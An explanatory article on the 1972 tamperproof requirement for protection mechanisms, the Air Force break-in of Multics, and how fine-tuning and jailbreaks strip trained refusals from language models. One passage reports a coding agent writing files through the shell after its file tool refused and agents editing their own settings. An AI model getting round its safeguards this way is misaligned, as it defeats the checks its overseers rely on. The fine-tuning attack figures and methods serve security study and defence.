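# Tamperproof protection mechanisms and safety behaviour trained into AI model weights

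## The tamperproof requirement and safety training in AI models

A protection mechanism is the part of a computer system that controls what each person or program may do, such as open a file or change another user's password. Since 1972, computer security specialists have held that such a mechanism must be tamperproof, meaning that the people and programs it restricts cannot alter it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do not fit this rule well. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a weapon, but the refusals are stored in the same set of numbers as the model's abilities, so anyone who can change those numbers can also change the refusals.

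### The malicious user and the reference monitor

The tamperproof requirement comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force that reported the conclusions of a panel of specialists from universities, industry and government. The Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on one shared computer, for users who held different security clearances or none. No system on the market could do this safely, so commands bought separate machines, ran classified jobs at night, or cleared everybody to the highest level. The panel put the cost of these arrangements at about $100 million a year.

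Until then, computer security had mostly used locks, guards and encrypted lines to protect against outsiders. The panel worried about malicious users who already had a legitimate account and the right to write programs. Such a user "can simply modify an operating system to by-pass or suspend security controls". *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes how the attacker looks for a design flaw that gives supervisory control of the machine, then adds to the operating system or temporarily replaces parts of it. The attacker may also target the file that lists the authorised users, often with their passwords. The panel did not care whether the attacker was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee, and chose the word "malicious" partly to avoid arguments about motive.

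Anderson's remedy starts by dividing the system into subjects and objects. A subject is anything that can reach the system's resources, such as a user or a program. An object is anything a subject can reach: data, a program, a device, sometimes another subject. A table with subjects down the side and objects along the top records what kind of access each subject has to each object. The reference monitor is the idea that every attempt by a subject to reach an object must pass a check against this table. Anderson called the hardware and software that carry out the idea the "reference validation mechanism", and set three requirements for it:

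- It "must be tamper proof".
- It "must always be invoked".
- It "must be small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and the tests must be ones whose completeness somebody can assure.

Anderson thought the reason for the tamperproof requirement was obvious, since a check that an attacker can alter is useless. A less obvious consequence of requiring the check to run every time is that any programs exempt from it become part of the security apparatus, so they must be tamperproof and small themselves. The mechanism has to be small because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

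The Honeywell 635 computer, running the GCOS III operating system, failed all three requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but programs had to call the operating system to read from or write to a device, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check switched off. Even if the operating system is treated as the protection mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson cited the number of teams that had already broken in.

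The panel saw little value in these "tiger teams", groups of specialists who attack a system to test it. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but Anderson argued that a failed one shows only that the system's security is unknown. No known team had failed at that point. The same limit applies to AI models, because developers test their safeguards largely by attacking them.

### Tamperproof, tamper-resistant and bypass

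A file-permission check illustrates the terms. Suppose a company computer holds a file of salaries, with an attached list of the payroll clerks who may read it. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system looks up the user in the list and allows or denies access. The policy is the rule that the mechanism enforces, which here is that only payroll clerks may read salaries. The mechanism consists of the checking code and the list. The subject is an engineer named O'Hara, who is not on the list.

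The example of O'Hara comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which remains a standard reference. They ask whether O'Hara could in any way access file X, and answer that reading the file's access list is not enough. One must also check whether O'Hara can change the list, or change the record of who may change the list, and so on upwards. The mechanism is tamperproof if O'Hara can make none of these changes and cannot rewrite the checking code.

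Now suppose that anyone who types a four-letter password may edit the list. O'Hara can then change the mechanism, but only by guessing the password, and one can count the guesses. A mechanism like this, which a subject can change with a measurable amount of effort, is tamper-resistant.

In a bypass, O'Hara gets around the mechanism without changing the list or the code. For example, O'Hara might read the salaries from last night's backup copy, which has no list attached. The mechanism still works exactly as designed, but the policy has failed. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked is meant to rule this out.

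### Work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder use the four-letter password to illustrate the work factor, a principle from physical security that involves comparing the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords. Someone typing one every five seconds would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all, while a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second, so whether the password is good enough depends on the attacker.

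Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the principle carried over well to computers. Many mechanisms have no systematic attack whose steps one could count. The attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or hunt for a programming mistake, and estimates of how long that will take are unreliable. Anderson's panel had put prices on the hunt all the same, in 1972 dollars:

| State of the Air Force system | Cost to the Air Force, per system | Estimated cost to a malicious user |
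|---|---|---|
| As it stood | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Designed and built afresh | $10 million | "blocked" |

The figures are informed guesses, and "blocked" was a hope about a system that did not exist yet. An Air Force team later broke into Multics, one of the systems that Anderson thought the best starting point. The second row had some support from experience. Engineers had recently spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to one large system after a successful attack, and a second team broke into the repaired version in less than a person-week.

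For AI models the usual equivalent is the attack budget, meaning the examples, training steps, computing time or money that a tester assumes an attacker will use. Saltzer and Schroeder's difficulty is smaller here in one respect, because a researcher with a copy of a model can run an attack and measure the resources it uses. But this measurement gives only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, since an untried attack may need less.

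### How safety training produces refusals

The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes them as "the parameters that define their behavior". A mid-sized model has several billion. To produce text, a computer turns the words so far into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the weights in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, appends it and starts again. The weights encode French and chemistry, but no line of the file contains a fact or a rule that a person could read.

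Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next word a little more probable. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that this stage supplies the model's broad abilities, while later training largely determines whether and when it refuses. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches refusal, and it uses two kinds of material.

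Demonstrations are worked examples. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) gives the common recipe: harmful prompts, each with a safe refusal as the answer to imitate. For each pair the procedure computes a loss,

L = −log P(refusal | harmful prompt; w),

where w stands for all the weights together. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 99% it is about 0.01. The procedure works out in which direction each weight should move to lower the loss, and takes a small step that way:

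w ← w − η∇L,

with η setting the size of the step. Thousands of repetitions make refusal the probable response to prompts of that sort, including (if things go well) prompts that were not among the examples.

Preference training uses comparisons in which people, or another AI model, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Zong and colleagues note that a newer method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Where there is a reward model, it is used only in training and plays no part in answering users.

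Safety training changes the numerical values in a model's weight file, which gives the model a tendency to refuse harmful prompts. It adds no list of forbidden topics and no checking code. *Safety for Whom?*, a 2026 paper on the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, represents this tendency as a refusal probability B(x) between 0 and 1 for any prompt x. Under the intended policy, B(x) would be 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every other, but the trained model only approximates this. Training that raises the refusal probability on harmful prompts can also raise it on similar harmless ones, so that the model turns away legitimate questions.

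An experiment by Zong and colleagues gives some idea of where in the weights the tendency to refuse lies. They took two models of the same design, one of which had been safety-trained on about 15,000 examples, and copied selected weights from it into the other. They tested the resulting hybrids on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, 30 from each of three collections. When they copied only the attention weights, which relate one part of a text to another, the hybrid refused 5, 2 and 10 of the 30. When they copied only the MLP weights, which process each position in the text separately, it refused 19, 17 and 27, but it also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. A second pair of models showed the same advantage for MLP weights, though on one collection the MLP hybrid refused only 4 of 30.

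Refusal is therefore spread unevenly through the network, but this does not mean it could be separated from the rest of the model and locked. The MLP weights are ordinary working parts that every such model has before safety training begins. The researchers copied these weights over block by block, and in five of six trials some additions made the hybrid model refuse less. The samples are small, and both pairs consist of fairly small models, but the result is hard to reconcile with a self-contained "refusal module".

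### Three levels of access

How vulnerable safety training is depends on what an attacker can access. Attackers with the least access can only send prompts to a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that the developer of such a model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who uses it for what. These attackers cannot access the weights, so the trained refusals are literally tamperproof against them. They can still bypass the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. A late-2025 update to the International AI Safety Report found that sophisticated attackers could break safeguards about half the time within ten attempts, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

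Customers of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights without seeing them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and some providers sell it for hosted models. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer then sends prompts to the resulting private version. Ten examples were enough to weaken the safety training of GPT-3.5. A provider can screen the examples and test the new version before switching it on. This is similar to an Air Force computing centre in 1972 accepting operating system patches from its users after reviewing each one, which would have alarmed Anderson's panel.

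Whoever holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without supervision, edit the weights directly, and leave out any filter that the developer supplied to run beside it. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the file. Hosted models are also at some risk, since insiders and thieves may get hold of their weights, as *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* notes. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already has thousands of model versions with their safeguards deliberately removed.

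Anderson's scheme assumed that users were identified and the machine was physically protected by other means. This was reasonable for a guarded computer room. But a person who has downloaded a model's weights controls the machine they run on, so no safeguard inside the file can rely on protection outside it.

### The model itself as subject

So far the subject has been a person, but it can also be a model. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output can run commands, edit files or fetch web pages. The program's own behaviour then needs restraining, whether it goes wrong by mistake or because somebody has hidden instructions in a web page it reads. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's requirements to such agents. It compares an agent to an operating system with most of its protections missing, because whatever the model outputs runs with the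 full authority of the person whose computer it is on.

Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found both a bypass of the protection mechanism and access to part of it. The bypass occurred in Gemini CLI, whose file tool refused to write outside the assigned folder. In all five runs with a live model, the agent wrote the file through the command line instead, in four of them after the file tool had refused. All three agents could also write to their own settings files, which are part of the mechanism, when they ran in the mode that skips approval prompts. Li and colleagues did not test whether the programs then adopted the changed settings. They ran only five trials per condition, and they calculate that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

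An agent at work normally cannot write to its own weights, but it can reach what surrounds the model, such as settings, permission lists and logs, and the text that the model receives. Because the agent can reach that text, Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, rejects giving a model a list of prohibitions to enforce on itself. This makes the untrusted component its own reference monitor, and a written instruction meets none of the three requirements, since later text can reverse it or the model may fail to attend to it. Li and colleagues reach the same verdict on rules in the prompt. They also mark defences that train a model to rank some instructions above others as failing on tampering and verification and as only partly safe from bypass.

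Extending the tamperproof requirement to safety training seems slightly too quick. A rule in the prompt is part of the same input as the attacker's text, so it is fair to say that the attacker can tamper with it. A trained disposition is stored in the weights, which a hostile web page does not alter. If the page still makes the model do what the attacker wants, the attacker has bypassed the mechanism rather than changed it. The practical result may be no better, but the remedy differs, because guarding the weights more closely would not help.

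*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong tool for agents altogether. Refusal suits harmful replies because the harm is in the text. Whether an action is harmful depends on what authority the user granted, and the output does not contain that information. Deleting a folder, for instance, is fine if the owner asked for it. On this view, limits on action belong at the point where the agent acts. Work on monitors placed there tends to assume that Anderson's conditions hold. For example, in the threat model of *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the attacker can influence what the agent reads and knows the policy, but cannot disable the monitor or change the policy. Whoever deploys such a monitor still has to ensure that the attacker can do neither.

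### Five questions for any protection mechanism

Anderson's requirements and the work factor lead to the same five questions for a 1970s operating system and for a chatbot's refusals.

- Who is the subject? It may be a person with a prompt box, a fine-tuning customer, a holder of the weights, or the model acting as an agent. A mechanism can be tamperproof for one of these and wide open to another.
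- Can the subject change the mechanism, or the data it relies on? The route matters as well as the answer, since a fine-tuning service is a route that the provider itself opened.
- Is the mechanism always consulted? Trained refusals are peculiar in this respect. The weights that carry them take part in every answer, yet nothing guarantees that a refusal results when the policy calls for one.
- Can anyone verify it? A few hundred lines of code allow a proof. Several billion weights have so far allowed mainly testing, and a run of failed attacks leaves the matter where Anderson left it, unknown.
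- What does defeating it cost, in examples, computing time, money or skill, and can the likely attacker afford that?

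## Multics: a protected mechanism and the Air Force team that broke it

Multics was an operating system that let many people use one large computer at once, and security was one of its main goals from the start. MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began work on it in 1965. They planned a "computer utility", a central service for customers whose interests might conflict, so each customer's programs and files had to be protected from other customers.

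Other shared computers of the time offered very little protection. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls the Q-32, an experimental machine in Santa Monica that he trained on in 1965. Its hardware gave every program the same privileges, so any user's program could overwrite the operating system. Schaefer and a few colleagues got tired of waiting for storage space and wrote a program that took over the system, moved other users' programs and changed the internal tables to match. Other users altered the scheduling rules in their own favour. When the staff added monitoring programs, users aborted or replaced them, and the hardware could not prevent it.

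### Rings, gates and the check on every memory access

Multics divided memory into segments, each holding a program or a collection of data. Every segment had an access control list naming the users who could read, write or run it. Suppose the salary file from the earlier example is a segment and O'Hara is not on its list. When O'Hara logs in, the system starts a process that runs programs on O'Hara's behalf. Those programs can reach only the segments in the process's memory. The supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, checks a segment's list before adding the segment to that memory, so it will not add the salary file.

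But the list and the supervisor's own code also sit in memory, and O'Hara can write programs in machine language. Multics protected them with levels of privilege called rings. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes eight rings, numbered 0 to 7. A process has the most privilege in ring 0 and the least in ring 7, and anything it may do in one ring it may also do in every lower-numbered ring. The most privileged parts of the supervisor ran in ring 0, and users' programs ran in higher-numbered rings, such as ring 4.

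Each segment has a descriptor, a short record with on/off flags for reading, writing and executing, and numbers that set how far outward each permission extends. If the number for writing is w, a program running in ring r can write to the segment only when

the write flag is on, and r ≤ w.

For a segment that holds access lists, w would be 0. O'Hara's program runs in ring 4, and since 4 is greater than 0, the processor stops the write. The processor makes this comparison on every memory reference. It has to read the descriptor anyway to find where the segment begins, so the check adds little work and a program cannot skip it.

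Ordinary programs still need the supervisor for tasks such as printing a file or changing the access list on one of their own files. They enter it through gates, which are locations in the supervisor's code that the descriptor lists as permitted entrances. A jump to a gate moves the process into the inner ring, and the processor blocks a jump to any other location. The caller can therefore choose a service, but the supervisor's code controls how the extra privilege is used from the first instruction.

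This leaves a problem with the addresses that a caller passes to the supervisor. Suppose O'Hara asks the supervisor to put a result at an address inside the password file. The supervisor is in ring 0 and may write there, so it must first check that O'Hara could have done so from ring 4. On the first Multics machine, the Honeywell 645, software did much of the work of enforcing the rings, including this check. Schroeder and Saltzer's design moved the check into the processor, which Honeywell built as the 6180. The Air Force did most of its testing on the 645.

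### What the Air Force team found

The Air Force's computer centre at the Pentagon wanted one machine for users at every level from unclassified to top secret. Honeywell declined a first proposal to strengthen Multics for this because it thought the system was already secure enough, so the Air Force set out to show that it was not. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Lieutenant Paul Karger and Major Roger Schell (1974) reported on work done between March 1972 and June 1973. The immediate question was whether Multics could hold Secret and Top Secret material side by side.

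Karger and Schell had both helped to develop Multics at MIT, which gave rise to a story that they had used special access to break in. They deny this in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They had left the project months before anyone thought of the evaluation, and they attacked the systems at MIT and at Honeywell in Phoenix from ordinary accounts, using computer time the Air Force had bought. Any user at MIT could read the source code.

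They found three kinds of flaws. One was in the hardware, where an instruction that told the 645 to execute a second instruction could, under certain conditions, skip the permission check on whatever the second instruction read or wrote.

The most useful software flaw was in how Multics handled addresses from callers. Van Vleck, one of the system's developers, traces it in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* to an obsolete gate left over from a student's thesis project. The gate no longer did anything, but it still handled its arguments wrongly, and the team used it to make the supervisor modify itself. They then installed a tool that could read any file and change any location in memory. This was tampering in the full sense, and it required only an ordinary account and a call that the hardware allowed.

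The procedural flaws were in how people ran the system. Van Vleck wrote the code that scrambled the stored passwords. It squared each password and threw away some of the digits, which left an attacker only 32 candidates to try. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, made the squares come out wrong. The team had to build special tables to get around this, but still needed only a few hundred attempts. At a meeting they handed Van Vleck his own password on a slip of paper. The team also reset the dates Multics kept of when each file had last changed. They had practised on a second Multics machine at an Air Force base, so there was little for anyone at MIT to notice.

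Karger and Schell concluded that Multics could not be certified as secure and was unfit for use where some users had no clearance. They still rated it well above its contemporaries. They thought it was acceptable in a "benign" setting, where all users had Secret or Top Secret clearances, and was a good base for a better system.

### The hidden entry point

The team also wanted to know whether an attacker could plant a trap door, a hidden way into the system, in the product Honeywell delivered to its customers. An early trap door on the 645 responded only to a password, so that nobody would trigger it by accident or in routine testing. The team planted another in the development copy of Multics for the 6180 at MIT. Honeywell shipped it, and the team confirmed that it had reached the Air Force's machine in the Pentagon basement.

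They had made this trap door harmless, though changing one instruction would have armed it. Their 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an intensive security audit at General Motors, another customer, turned up an odd error code. Van Vleck writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180, but Karger and Schell's account is more credible because they planted this one themselves.

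The rings did not protect against this attack. A user at the Pentagon could not have inserted the trap door, but someone with access to the development system in Massachusetts could, and the customer itself then installed the altered supervisor in ring 0.

In their 2002 retrospective, Karger and Schell considered this demonstration much more important than any individual flaw. They called testing by friendly hackers useless against such a trap door, because a tester who does not know the password will never open it, but they granted that this testing finds other flaws. They also doubted that intrusion-detection software would catch a professional, who would rehearse the attack elsewhere and then erase the evidence, as they had done.

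They also concluded that systems had become less secure since Multics. Its programming language, PL/I, and its hardware had made buffer overflows rare. In these errors, a program writes past the end of its allotted space, and in 2002 exploiting them was among the most common ways to break into a computer. Multics was also smaller. Its ring 0 code was about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people then considered very large, while a single security module for Linux, with an example policy, was 1,767 kilobytes in 2002. Schell was an interested party because he had helped design a commercial product that the retrospective recommends, but these comparisons do not depend on his opinion of it.

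### Security kernels and the Orange Book

Honeywell added labels for classification levels to Multics and shipped them to every customer, so people writing programs for it had to make them work with the new controls. A company press release falsely claimed that the Air Force had now "certified" the system. Karger and Schell had asked for the more drastic step of rebuilding the system around a security kernel. The kernel is a small core that contains the whole reference monitor and little else, so that people can check it completely.

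Work on a kernel for Multics began in 1974. In *The Multics Kernel Design Project*, Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer describe a plan for a version that outsiders could audit and report that the engineering experiments had gone well. They conclude only that verifiable kernels "may someday be feasible". The Air Force had by then ended its support. In August 1976 it stopped all its computer security work, even though the project was cheap by military standards and other services wanted the result.

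The ideas survived in the Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the cover of its 1983 draft. It sorted systems into seven classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. It used the term "trusted computing base" for all the parts of a system that enforce the security policy. From the second-lowest class upward, this base had to run in its own area, where outsiders could not alter its code or data. From class B2, the developers also had to explain in writing why nobody could tamper with the mechanism or bypass it, and from class B3 they had to remove from the base everything not needed for protection.

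Class A1 required the same features as B3 but more evidence: a mathematical model of the policy, a formal description of the design, and a demonstration that the two agreed. Developers also had to keep their compiler under strict control and ensure that each customer received an exact copy of the master. The trap door had shown the need for these controls. Developers only had to argue informally that the program matched the design, because proving the actual code correct was beyond the technology of the time.

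Multics reached B2, two classes below the top class, A1, in 1985. The very few systems that reached A1 included Honeywell's SCOMP, a small communications computer, and GEMSOS, the kernel that Schell had worked on. Engineers also designed an A1 kernel for the VAX, a popular computer of the 1980s, and showed that a full commercial operating system could run on top of it. According to Karger and Schell, vendors said that customers would not pay for this much assurance, and customers said that no mainstream vendor had offered it.

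### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The missing proof of the code came in 2009, when an Australian team verified seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines. They proved that the code follows its specification for every possible input, which took about 20 person-years. Later proofs covered the rule that no program can change memory without permission, which is roughly the rule O'Hara faced.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company's partner Theorem, in some cases after repairing bugs. A separate program can check every step, so readers do not have to trust Claude's reasoning, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem is the right one.

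Comparing 123 with one overstates how much more productive verification has become, because the theorems about the libraries are mostly much narrower than the one about seL4. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof establishes that test programs built from it, running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. That excludes a class of error that attackers have exploited for decades, but it does not establish that a mechanism enforces a policy. The change in effort still matters for Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to verify. If proofs take little work, engineers can verify larger mechanisms, and more of them.

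### Was any mechanism ever tamperproof?

The record gives some support to the objection that no real system has ever met the standard, which would make it an odd one to apply to AI models. The 645's circuits let forbidden accesses through, however good the code was. Researchers have known since 2014 that on some memory chips a program can flip bits in memory that doesn't belong to it by reading its own memory very rapidly. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler translated the code correctly.

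The best-known form of the argument concerns compilers. Karger and Schell pointed out in 1974 that a compromised compiler could insert a trap door whenever it translated a certain part of the operating system. It could also recognise its own source code and insert the same malicious code into every new version of itself. The trap door would then survive even if every line of source code were clean, so the Pentagon's contractual right to recompile Multics from source did not guarantee a system free of trap doors. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Van Vleck quotes the lecture's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" until Karger and Schell sent him a copy.

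The objection is literally right, since "tamperproof" has always meant tamperproof against particular subjects, assuming that other things work. But the flaws in Multics had definite locations, such as a gate, an instruction or a password routine. In February 1974 Saltzer (1974) circulated *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered holes that people had reported and a colleague had verified, but that nobody had yet fixed at MIT. Somebody could repair the code, try the attack again and take the hole off the list. The developers replaced the password scheme quickly. On the 6180 the processor checked callers' addresses. Van Vleck says that the break-in prompted this change, but Schroeder and Saltzer had described the design in October 1971, five months before the evaluation began, so the break-in at most confirmed the need for it.

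This sort of check is possible even for Thompson's compiler. David A. Wheeler later worked out a method that compiles the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect program bit by bit.

Being able to repair a system does not make it secure. Karger and Schell insisted that patches could not save a badly designed system, and their own trap door remained at the Pentagon for a year or more before an auditor found it by chance. Still, the engineers always had a separate part to examine, and could confirm that a repair had changed only that part. The experiments with copied weights found no such part in an AI model.

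## GPT-3.5 and Llama 2: safety training weakened by ten examples

The procedure that trained a model to refuse requests can also train it to stop refusing, and it adjusts the relevant weights without anyone knowing which ones they are. The Air Force team, by contrast, had to find a flaw in Multics before they could change it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first well-known demonstration of removing refusals this way. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with about seven billion weights.

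### From openly harmful to harmless data

Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI or Meta prohibits, and tested the models on them before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, rated the harmfulness of each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

Each openly harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. Another set, of ten examples written by hand, had no harmful content but encouraged the model to put obedience above everything else. The harmless data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, which a company might well use to adapt a chatbot.

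| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedience" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The "obedience" row gives the highest rate across several lengths of training. The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions for each dataset.

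None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, and ten examples could hardly have covered 11 prohibited uses. The models had learned a general willingness to comply.

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, and the company's checks on training data did not stop it. On Llama 2, the attack took five weight updates. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the models to refuse. The $0.20 excludes the time the researchers spent choosing examples, but it is still far below the $3,000 work factor that Anderson's panel had estimated for an unrepaired Air Force system.

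The harmless datasets did less damage, but a well-meaning customer could cause it without noticing. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high school students, trusts the original safety training and never tests the result. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals. The researchers suggest that the original safety training may have covered these topics less well, or that the difference comes from the pretraining text.

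The researchers concede that the harmfulness rate ignores how much harm an answer could do. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the usage policy, so a rude joke could count the same as a working recipe for a poison. The researchers did check that the fine-tuned models still worked normally on harmless tasks, and found them slightly better on a few.

### Why the first words matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

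A small example with invented numbers shows why this makes refusals fragile. Suppose a burglar asks a model how to get into a locked house, and the reply can open in only two ways, with "Sure" or with "I cannot". A reply that opens with "I cannot" never gives the instructions. The probability of a harmful reply is then

P(harmful reply) = P("Sure") × P(instructions | "Sure"),

where the last term is the probability that the model goes on to give the instructions once it has begun with "Sure".

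| Stage | P("Sure") | P(instructions given "Sure") | P(harmful reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| After safety training | 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.00085 |
| After fine-tuning on a few harmful examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Safety training cut the harmful reply from 63% to less than 0.1%, and nearly all of the change is in the first column. Anyone who tests this model with ordinary prompts will find it very safe.

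Now an attacker fine-tunes the model on a harmful example that begins with "Sure". The loss is the sum of the losses for each step of the reply. The opening contributes −log 0.001, about 6.9, and the rest, treated here as a single step, contributes −log 0.85, about 0.16, so about 98% of the loss comes from the opening. The model computes a score for each possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the score of the wanted word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. This value is 0.999 for the opening and 0.15 for the rest. Fine-tuning therefore acts most strongly on the opening, which is the part that safety training changed, and the attacker needs to change very little else.

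Real models behave much like this. On the same 330 instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then took the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, and forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase. Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned in pretraining that text which begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

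In the opposite experiment, the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and the safety-trained Llama 2 went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. On harmful answers, the token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples quickly reversed this. The attack success rate (the harmfulness rate under attack) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. As in the invented example, the loss was largest on the opening tokens, and their probabilities changed most.

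Safety training goes no further than the opening of a reply, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the training material. People who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse. Preference training uses the model's own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there is almost no harmful text later in them to penalise.

The researchers tested whether the opening of a response is the weak point by changing the fine-tuning procedure so that it strongly resisted changes to the first five tokens. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary procedure. Harmless customisation still worked, though slightly less well, with accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rising to 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because protecting a few tokens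 would not help much if the refusals depended on something else. The defence suits only a provider that runs the training itself, because somebody with a copy of the weights would use the ordinary procedure.

Another remedy is to make refusals deeper, so that a model can still refuse after it has begun a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on artificial replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of a harmful answer from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though in several cases less so than the original. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reported a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100 of the reply.

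### The ability stays in the weights

Because refusals are shallow, ten examples can change the opening of a reply, but they are far too few to teach a model the content of harmful answers across 11 categories. The base version of Llama 2 already gave harmful answers to more than two thirds of the test instructions, so the content came from pretraining. Safety training made the model unlikely to produce that content but did not remove it.

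Fine-tuning, including safety training, commonly changes which of its abilities a model uses much faster than it adds or deletes abilities. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, offer a similar explanation for why their attack, described below, was so easy to train. They suspect that fine-tuning left the model's computation of the answer unchanged and altered only the form in which it came out, but they did not test this.

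### TamperBench: 21 models in 2026

The 2023 attacks used two models that are now old, and developers may have since learned to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to eight billion weights each. Five of them had extra training meant to make them resist attack.

Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on every model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data to represent accidental damage, six fine-tuned it on harmful data in different forms, and one disturbed its internal calculations while it ran, without changing the weights. Earlier studies had usually tried only one set of training settings, which can make a model look robust when the settings were just badly chosen. For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues used a program to try 40 combinations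 of settings and kept the most harmful result.

A result counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, dropped by at most a tenth of its original value. Without this limit, the search can find models that comply with every request but have little knowledge left. When the search ignored ability, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%, and the resulting model would be little help to a criminal.

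The StrongREJECT score measures compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI judge checks whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against them. Those with seven or eight billion weights and no added defence scored 0.86 to 0.90.

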